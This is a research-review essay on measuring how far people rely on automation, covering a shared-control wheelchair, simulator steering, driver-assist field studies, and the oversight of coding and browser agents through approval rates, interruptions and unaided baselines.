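Eye movements may not reliably measure trust. Lee found that operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it, and Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from only three correlations in two studies, one of which had six participants. Patton also describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which a higher workload made people both look at the automated task less and trust it less, so a researcher who tracked only their eyes would have concluded that their trust had risen.

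Finally, anyone who reports a correlation between control time and trust should calculate it separately for each agent, or use a model that allows for differences between agents, people and levels of difficulty:

*trust* = *agent* + *person* + *difficulty* + *b* · *control time*

The first three terms are the typical rating for that agent, that person's tendency to give high or low ratings, and the effect of an easier or harder round. If *b* is close to zero, control time adds almost no information about trust beyond those three terms. If the first missile experiment had used five equally good agents, its correlation of −0.80 would probably have been much closer to zero.

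## Using the measures in cars and assistive robots

An uncorrected error in a wheelchair or a car can injure someone, whereas an uncorrected bad aim in the missile game loses the player a few points. Researchers therefore can't let people crash to get a clean comparison, and dangerous errors are so rare on real roads that a study may record hardly any. People also use this assistance to have less to do, so a low manual control time may only mean that the product works.

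### A wheelchair that needs little steering

In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a powered wheelchair that plans its own route while the user adjusts its speed and direction with a joystick. Twenty-one adults without disabilities travelled about 25 metres along a narrow corridor, zigzagging around whiteboards and inflatable dummies. Each person did this twice by hand, twice as a passenger while the chair drove itself, and twice with shared control.

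| | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick input | 61.2% | None | 14.0% |
| Average time | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Collisions in 42 runs | 27 | 158 | 18 |

Joystick input under shared control was about a quarter of its level under manual control, which gives an input-based delegated share of 1 − 14.0/61.2, or 77%. Shared control had 89% fewer collisions than the autonomous runs, in which the chair hit something nearly four times per run, so the little input that people gave probably came when it mattered. The delegated share alone would look like heavy reliance on a chair that often hit things.

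Brief pushes could also have a large effect. In most blended systems the user doesn't choose the weight on their own input, but this chair raises it when the user gives more joystick signals. If *k* is the number of signals in a short period, the user's share in planning the path is

*w* = 1 − exp(−*k*)

The paper omits the minus sign needed to keep the share from being negative. One signal gives the user a 63% share and three give 95%, so time spent pushing the joystick understates the user's influence.

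The evidence that shared control beats manual control is weaker. The difference between 18 and 27 collisions is not statistically significant (p = 0.126), and everyone used the modes in the same order, with shared control last. By then people had practised and had ridden twice while the chair drove itself, so they may have learned where it tended to hit things. Xu and colleagues also cite a different controller for the autonomous mode, so the software may explain part of the drop from 158 collisions.

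A researcher looking for over-reliance would have to examine the seconds before each of the 18 collisions. If the obstacle was in plain view and the joystick was idle, the user probably should have stepped in. If the user was already pushing the joystick, the chair's slow response is a more likely cause. Several participants complained of a delay that made them push more and then overcorrect. The extra joystick input also makes people seem less reliant than they are.

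The results may not carry over to people who need a wheelchair. Someone with little strength in their hands might be unable to steer for a whole manual run, and each correction would take them more effort. So they could be right to accept an awkward but safe route that a participant in this study would have been right to change.

### Haptic and switched steering

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of sharing the steering in a driving simulator. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at a Dutch university. They wore a virtual reality headset and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. Their speed was fixed at 50 km/h, so they only had to steer.

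Each participant drove once by hand and then eight times with automation, four in each mode, in random order. In the haptic mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel. In the switched mode, a driver whose force on the wheel exceeded a small threshold got full control, and control started to return to the automation once the driver had stayed below the threshold for a second. Every automated drive included a planted error in which the car steered towards a motorcyclist. After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

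George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes and found four of them. With haptic control, drivers reacted sooner to the error, kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist, used less peak force and took over more often. They found no evidence of the other four predicted differences, which were in how much driver and automation pushed against each other, how often drivers reversed the steering, how smooth the drive was and how far the car strayed from the automation's path.

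The difference in takeovers partly depends on how the researchers counted them. In the haptic mode, a takeover began whenever the driver started to push against the automation. In the switched mode, the driver kept control for at least a second after each push, so two pushes half a second apart counted as one takeover. Like the merging rule for corrections, this lowers the count, but only in the switched mode. The researchers also defined the start of a reaction differently in each mode. The longer time to collision is better evidence that haptic control helped, because time to collision was defined the same way in both modes.

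The researchers also made 15 predictions about how behaviour would relate to the ratings, and only one held. The more drivers and automation pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions (p = 0.001). The number of takeovers had no detectable relationship with any rating. Drivers who reacted later had a stronger sense of sufficient control (p = 0.014), the opposite of the prediction. Dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by the 15 tests gives 0.003, and the first result is still significant at that level, but the reaction-time result is not.

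The second result may arise because drivers who feel in control become complacent. George and colleagues doubt this because haptic control produced both a stronger sense of control and faster reactions. But their statistical model already adjusts for the difference between modes. Haptic control could speed up everyone's reactions while, within each mode, drivers who feel more in control still react later. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. Under either explanation, a driver's sense of control is poor evidence that they will step in promptly.

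Several other results are exploratory, meaning that George and colleagues hadn't predicted them and didn't correct for the number of tests:

- Drivers gave the haptic mode higher ratings for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust.
- With haptic control, drivers who pushed against the automation more also felt more in control.
- Drivers who strayed further from the automation's path trusted it more, although one might expect straying to be a sign of distrust.

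The experiment probably shows drivers at their most alert. The researchers had warned them that the automation might cause collisions, and on every drive it did something that could cause one. The single manual drive is also a limited baseline because it always came first.

What counts as good performance also depends on the system's purpose. De Winter and colleagues report Abbink's view that haptic control is meant to keep drivers involved so that they catch errors, not to improve performance. By that standard, a relative performance score near zero is acceptable on an uneventful stretch of road, and the score during failures matters much more.

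### Hands on the wheel, attention elsewhere

Many cars on sale can keep their speed, distance and lane while the driver supervises. Automation errors that the driver misses would be the most direct evidence of over-reliance, but they are hard to collect. If the automation makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles and the driver is inattentive a fifth of the time, a study covering 12,000 miles would include about 12 errors, and the driver would be inattentive during two or three of them. Field researchers therefore mostly record what drivers do with their hands and eyes.

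Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT lent Volvos with the Pilot Assist system to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks each. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) used video to measure how often drivers took both hands off the wheel or did something else that occupied their hands and usually their eyes, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The researchers split the drivers into three groups because the car's software changed twice during the study. The figures cover limited-access roads such as motorways.

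| Group and weeks | Other activity, driving by hand | Other activity, Pilot Assist | Both hands off, Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 1.5% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 2.0% | 7.9 |

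Group B shows why a hand on the wheel is not the same as supervision. Its drivers had at least one hand on the wheel practically all the time, yet the share of time they spent on other activities more than tripled. But the later figure comes from only 0.6 hours of driving with Pilot Assist by ten people. Other activities took up about a quarter of that time, or roughly nine minutes, so one or two long meals at the wheel could account for much of the increase.

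Group C provides far more data. Its drivers did things other than drive about a third of the time when using Pilot Assist, roughly twice as often as when they drove by hand, although the difference was statistically significant only in the first two weeks. Their training had stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups' training stressed its limits. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) had already reported an increase in disengagement over time, but it used an earlier version of group A's data, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

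Hours of use and attention also gave conflicting evidence about reliance. All three groups used Pilot Assist for fewer hours in the second half of the study, which looks like less reliance, but groups A and B paid less attention when they did use it. Cautious drivers may have stopped using the system, so drivers who were comfortable with it accounted for a larger share of the later hours. Researchers can check for this by following individual drivers instead of comparing group averages.

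A second IIHS and MIT study suggests how reminders can get drivers to put their hands on the wheel without paying attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The car used small turning forces on the wheel to infer that the driver's hands were on it. If it detected none for a while, it showed a visual reminder, then added sounds, and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

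| Reminders per 1,000 miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated further | 4.2 | 1.5 |

In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and last weeks, and glances away from the road (not counting the car's display) rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. A researcher who looked only at the escalated reminders would miss these changes and might conclude that drivers had become more attentive. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned how long they could do other things before the warnings became unpleasant.

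The sensor could be wrong in both directions. In 52% of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began, presumably without turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Some drivers triggered the sensor by nudging the wheel with a knee. Drivers ended 2,550 of the 3,858 reminders by nudging the wheel. Counting every steering input as a correction would make drivers seem very watchful, even though these nudges corrected nothing. Inputs in the few seconds after a reminder should therefore be counted separately.

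The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it, mainly because the message appeared on a screen in the middle of the car. The study can't show how attentive drivers were over whole trips, because the researchers coded the video only around reminders. It also can't show whether behaviour had settled after a month. A few drivers received far more reminders than the rest, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

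Other evidence suggests that automation can make drivers more attentive. The AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* tested how drivers respond to signals while driving, and reports a higher workload with partial automation than without it. The researchers suggest that people may have paid more attention to their surroundings when the automation was on. This need not contradict the Volvo results, since drivers who know their responses are being measured may supervise more carefully than they do on their daily commute. De Winter and colleagues also mention experiments in which automation improved drivers' awareness of the situation, which can happen when they have a reason to stay attentive.

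A field study should therefore record where drivers look, both when the automation is on and when they drive by hand, and report the difference. For other activities in group C, the difference was about 17 percentage points in the first two weeks and 15 in the last two. The car's own monitoring may not be good enough for this, since many vehicles don't adequately check whether the driver is looking at the road, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Even a good camera records only the direction of the eyes, and a driver can look at the car ahead while thinking about work.

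Inattention alone is also not over-reliance. A driver who eats a sandwich while the car keeps its lane is no worse off until the car makes an error that they would have caught. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people are safer with partial automation or without it, since the extra support may or may not outweigh the extra distraction.

### What takeovers per mile measure

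Takeovers per mile are easy to calculate from a car's log, but most takeovers have little to do with a driver noticing an error, so counting them all as corrections would mostly measure how often people turn off the main road. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. After removing unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, they had 6,206 (38%) left.

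The type of road can change the takeover rate even when the driver's behaviour stays the same. Suppose someone takes over once every 10 miles on motorways and once every 2 miles in town. In a month with 80 motorway miles and 20 town miles they take over 18 times, and in a month with 50 of each they take over 30 times. The rate per mile rises by two thirds, although the driver is no more cautious. Calculating a separate rate for each type of road avoids this problem.

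Drivers also take over when the car reaches its limits. In *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied cases in which the automation switched itself off. These takeovers are forced, as they were when the missile-game agent stopped moving, so they shouldn't count as corrections.

Manufacturers can change the rate with a software update. Volvo told Reagan and colleagues that its updates let drivers steer more by hand before the lane-centring support became inactive. A driver who kept making the same small adjustments would therefore have interrupted the support less often after the update. A company could also change the rate by, for instance, telling test drivers to take over near every school.

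Whether a system stays on when the driver steers may also affect how willing drivers are to step in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of partly automated cars, some with systems that stay on and others with systems that switch off. Owners of systems that stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free when the traffic or road ahead looked worrying. Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that people may hesitate to intervene if they have to reactivate the system every time. The survey measured what people said they would do, and people who like to steer may also choose different cars. Still, comparing takeovers between brands is risky when the same turn of the wheel ends automation in one car but not in another.

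The start of a takeover is also ambiguous. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. A log of the automation's status would therefore record many interventions late.

### Substitutes for an unaided drive

Nobody can make the same trip twice in identical traffic, so field data contain no true unaided baseline. Comparing the moments before and after a takeover doesn't provide one. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. Drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, because braking takes time to work and the automation might have let the car get even closer.

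One substitute, used by Reagan and colleagues, is the same driver's behaviour when driving by hand. It accounts for lasting differences between people, such as a habit of eating at the wheel. But drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and if they prefer long, empty stretches, they might have done other things there even when driving by hand. Restricting the comparison to similar roads and speeds only partly corrects for this.

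Researchers can also match individual episodes. Wang and Zhou compared episodes in which the driver took over while approaching a vehicle ahead with episodes from the same drives in which the automation stayed on during the approach. The episodes started at similar speeds but could differ in ways the matching did not account for, such as brake lights further up the road that made the driver nervous in one of them.

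Their third substitute is a model of a human driver. It is based on looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. A car that is 30 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second has a looming value of 6/30, or 0.20 per second. The model predicts how hard a person would brake, with a stronger response at higher speeds and shorter gaps. Wang and Zhou then simulated one second of human driving from the same starting point and compared it with what the car did:

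*excess looming* = *looming with the automation* − *looming with the simulated driver*

Suppose the automation doesn't brake, and a second later the gap is 24 metres and looming is 6/24, or 0.25. If the simulated driver would have slowed to a closing speed of 4 metres per second with a gap of 25 metres, their looming would be 4/25, or 0.16, so the excess is 0.09. Wang and Zhou found that a larger excess was associated with the automation being switched off afterwards.

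The same calculation could help find over-reliance. A researcher could look for episodes with a large excess in which the driver did nothing, then check the video to see whether the driver was watching the road. These episodes would only be candidates for over-reliance, because the automation may have been about to brake safely.

The model is also probably biased, because Wang and Zhou fitted it to 822 cases in which people had just taken over while closing in on another car. Many of those drivers were probably worried about the gap and may have braked harder than if they had been driving all along. Compared with them, the automation would seem to react too late. Fitting the model to ordinary manual driving by the same people would help check for this bias. The model also covers only braking behind another vehicle and looks only one second ahead, so it can't be used to judge a drift out of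 the lane or badly timed overtaking.

A fairer comparison would assign the use of automation at random. Commuters who drive the same road every day could receive a message each morning telling them whether to use automation that day. Over enough mornings, traffic and weather would be about the same on both kinds of day. Some people would ignore the message, so the researcher should group the days by the instruction, not by what drivers did. Crashes would still be too rare to compare, so the study would have to rely on more common events such as hard braking, even though an attentive driver sometimes has to brake hard too.

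## Using the measures with AI agents that do computer work

A coding agent can work for minutes or hours on a single instruction, editing files and running commands while its user does something else. Other agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing. Users can stop either kind at any moment, so this is still switched control, and the three measures apply with some changes.

| Measure | Equivalent with a computer agent | Where it breaks |
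|---|---|---|
| Manual control time | Share of steps or edits made by the person | Steps differ in size, and reading leaves no trace |
| Corrections | Interruptions, rejections, rewritten code | People may approve without reading |
| Unaided baseline | The same work without AI | People may refuse to do it |

### Counting steps and lines

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each used a browser agent for 20 tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget. On the ten tasks that everyone did, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. People took 18% of the steps, close to their share of the time (20%). The two shares could differ widely with a coding agent, which might spend ten minutes on one step.

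The researchers' formula for "intervention intensity" divides human steps by agent steps, which gives 23%, but they describe it in their table as the percentage of all actions that were human. They also report a total of 1,476 human steps in 400 tasks, or 3.7 per task, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. The difference may arise because the total includes pausing and resuming the agent.

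They also calculate a *handback rate*, the share of interventions after which the agent takes another step. It distinguishes people who fix something and hand back control from people who finish the task themselves. But someone who lets the agent fill in a form and then clicks "submit" also counts as not handing back, so a researcher should count interventions on the last step separately.

For code, the natural equivalent is the share of lines each party wrote. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work on public projects. On average, agents wrote 55% of the committed lines (those saved to the project), but this average describes few sessions well. The agent wrote at least 99% of the lines in 41% of sessions and none in 25%.

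A developer who writes every line may still rely on the agent. In sessions where developers wrote all the code, agents helped in other ways, such as explaining code and finding bugs. A developer who types a fix exactly where the agent said to has relied on the agent for the diagnosis.

Acceptance rates are also ambiguous. About 65% of the agents' lines survived when agents wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% when users and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the code may have been better in the first case or the users less careful. A security scan found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second, which fits the explanation that users were less careful, although the projects may also have differed.

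### Approving without reading

Some coding agents ask for permission before they act, which gives researchers the explicit yes or no that the missile game lacked. But approving takes one key press, and researchers can't tell from the log whether the person read the request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not show over-reliance. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received a planted request, partway through a session, to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

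If the testers rejected harmless requests 3% of the time, as ordinary users do with requests in general, their *d′* was only about 0.8. They may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change. Since August 2026, an automatic check has replaced most of these requests by default for many users, so older approval rates no longer describe typical use.

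People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Researchers should therefore report rejections of plans and of single actions separately. Users will reject some plans because they changed their minds, not because the agent made an error.

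Developers can also object after the agent has finished. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns (a turn is one instruction and the agent's work on it) and pushed back after about 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The pushback rate was about the same whoever wrote the code, but the rate of security flaws differed. Users may never complain about a security flaw because it is harder to notice than a button that doesn't work. The data also miss some of the strongest rejections, because a developer who abandons the agent's work entirely may never publish the log.

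### Delegating more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code before automatic checks became the default. Experienced users more often let the agent run without approving its actions, but they also interrupted it more often.

| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
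| Turns interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while someone who has switched approval off has to interrupt the agent. Suppose a new user and an experienced user each stop the agent 8 times in 100 turns. The new user refuses permission 6 times and interrupts twice, and the experienced user interrupts all 8 times. Counting only interruptions would make the experienced user look four times as watchful.

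Longer turns could have the same effect. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting after any action, they will interrupt about 10% of two-action turns and 40% of ten-action turns. Counting interruptions per action, or per minute of agent work, would correct for this.

The experienced users in this comparison may also have worked differently from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions was a heavy user who had averaged about five a day. Following the same people over time would show whether individuals change.

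Only some interruptions are corrections. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, because they wanted to take the next step themselves. If these proportions also hold for experienced users, they corrected the agent in only about 3% of turns.

### The Offloading Score

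A request to rename a variable and a request to build a whole app both count as one step. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to account for the difference by estimating how much work each AI-assisted step replaces. Their software records the screen, clicks and key presses, and an AI model turns the recording into a list of steps. Another model then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps that an average user would have needed without AI. If *n* is the actual number of steps and *m* is the number after these replacements, then

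*offloading score* = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

This is like the delegated share, but with steps instead of seconds and a simulated baseline instead of a measured one.

Suppose a developer takes 10 steps, 8 alone and 2 with AI. In one AI-assisted step, they accept changes that make an app fit a phone screen. In the other, they ask how to add a recipe search and read the plan. In Padmakumar and colleagues' examples, the simulated user needs 9 steps to replace the first and 7 to replace the second. That makes *m* = 8 + 9 + 7 = 24, and the score is (24 − 10) / 24, or 58%.

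To test the score, the researchers had 40 freelance developers build small web apps with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that time pressure increases reliance, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code attributed to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
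| Self-reported mental demand | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The number of AI interactions and the share of time spent using AI didn't differ significantly either. This is encouraging for the score but doesn't prove it is better than the other measures. The share of code from AI was nearly three times as high in the one-hour group, and a real difference can easily fail to reach significance with 20 people per group.

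A simpler measure also separated the groups. The share of steps that involved AI was 16.4% with one hour and 9.7% with four (*p* = 0.03). If *q* is this share and *k* is the average number of human steps that replace one AI-assisted step, the score is

*q*(*k* − 1) / (1 + *q*(*k* − 1))

Applying this to the group averages gives a *k* of about 6.0 for the one-hour group and 5.6 for the four-hour group. This rough calculation suggests that most of the difference in scores came from the share of AI-assisted steps, which can be measured without a simulated user.

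Both groups averaged 17 or 18 AI-assisted steps, but the one-hour group took fewer steps of their own, 132 compared with 157. They also reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of labelled interactions, compared with 11.9% in the other group.

### Testing the simulated user

Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 participants to judge replacements for five steps from their own sessions. The participants rated more than 85% of the replacements at least 3 out of 5 for plausibility. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and a plausible list can still be too long.

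The two published examples show how steps can be counted twice. After accepting the phone-screen changes, the developer tested the layout and ran the automated tests, but the nine simulated steps include both. In the recipe example, the AI supplied only a plan, which the developer then carried out, but the seven simulated steps include writing and testing the code. Without the duplicates, about seven steps remain in the first example and two in the second. In the worked example, *m* falls to 17 and the score falls from 58% to 41%.

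The score hardly changed when the researchers used a different model or reworded some of the steps, so the estimates are consistent, but they could all be too high. In another test, the researchers replaced a fifth of the AI-assisted steps with simulated human ones, and the average score fell by 12.9%. This is weak evidence because the replacement raises *n* and leaves *m* unchanged, so the score must fall under the formula.

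An estimate that is accurate for an average user could still be wrong for a particular person. If an expert could replace the two AI-assisted steps with 8 unaided steps and a beginner would need 32, the same behaviour should score 38% for the expert and 75% for the beginner. Some participants used AI for features they couldn't have built alone, so there was no unaided alternative to estimate. Padmakumar and colleagues chose an average user partly because personal estimates from a short recording would be noisy.

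METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, had the same problem when it estimated time instead of steps. It used a model to estimate, from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, and most were too long. One likely reason is that the staff specialise in their tasks and do them faster than a typical engineer.

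The staff appeared to finish their tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI, saving 33% to 92% of the time. If the estimated times without AI were double the true times, the true range would be from taking 33% longer with AI to saving 85% of the time. An error of this size matters most for people who gain little from AI. Epoch AI uses three models to make similar estimates for changes to the code of OpenAI's Codex, but averaging the models' estimates would not remove an error they share.

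In a small sample from one METR staff member, tasks they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. Counting those hours as time saved exaggerates the benefit.

Simulated users have similar limits when researchers want to know how someone would respond to a different agent. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulators that predict a developer's next message. Two simulators based on the person's own recorded session scored 51 and 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real replies. The two that were more generic scored 26 and 35, even though they had the same list of the person's goals. But in about half of its replays, even the best simulator asked for work that the real user had never requested. Counting corrections from such a simulator might therefore make people look more watchful than they are.

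The Offloading Score estimates how much work a person handed over, not whether they would have done it better, so it also doesn't measure over-reliance. To look for harm, Padmakumar and colleagues asked participants ten questions about how their finished app worked. Higher scores went with slightly worse answers, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be due to chance with 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 when they left out a group who had relied heavily on AI but still understood their code. Leaving out people who don't fit a trend will usually strengthen it, so the second figure is not good evidence for a general cut-off.

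### The vanishing unaided baseline

Measuring the unaided baseline avoids these problems, if people are willing to work without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial from early 2025 in which METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Mixing the two kinds of task avoided the practice problem that affects a single unaided session at the start.

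Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. Asking people how they would have done alone is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their unaided performance.

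If speed is the only goal, the developers over-relied on AI on average, because they took longer with it and were free not to use it. Some said that it made the work less effortful, which might have been worth the extra time. They were also selective. Becker and colleagues found that they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

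These results describe the tools of early 2025 and are no guide to current ones. METR began a new trial in August 2025, and this time the estimates were of a speedup. In METR's update on that trial (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more time for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

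METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably also contributed.

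AI can look much less useful in a trial if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes alone. AI saves 10 minutes on six of them and 80 minutes on the other four. The average saving is 38%, but if the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving is 10%. A researcher might then conclude that the developer relies on AI too much, even though the tasks that best justify the reliance are missing from the data.

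Time has also become harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and others ran several agents at once, so adding up the length of every agent session would count the same hour more than once. METR's transcript analysis avoids this by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window once if the person typed anything during it. However, it misses any window a person spends reading the agent's code without typing.

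METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks, so that nobody can withhold the tasks best suited to AI. Another option is to assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

Researchers can also plant errors in code that an agent has written and count how many the agent's users miss. This method does not require anyone to do the whole job unaided.
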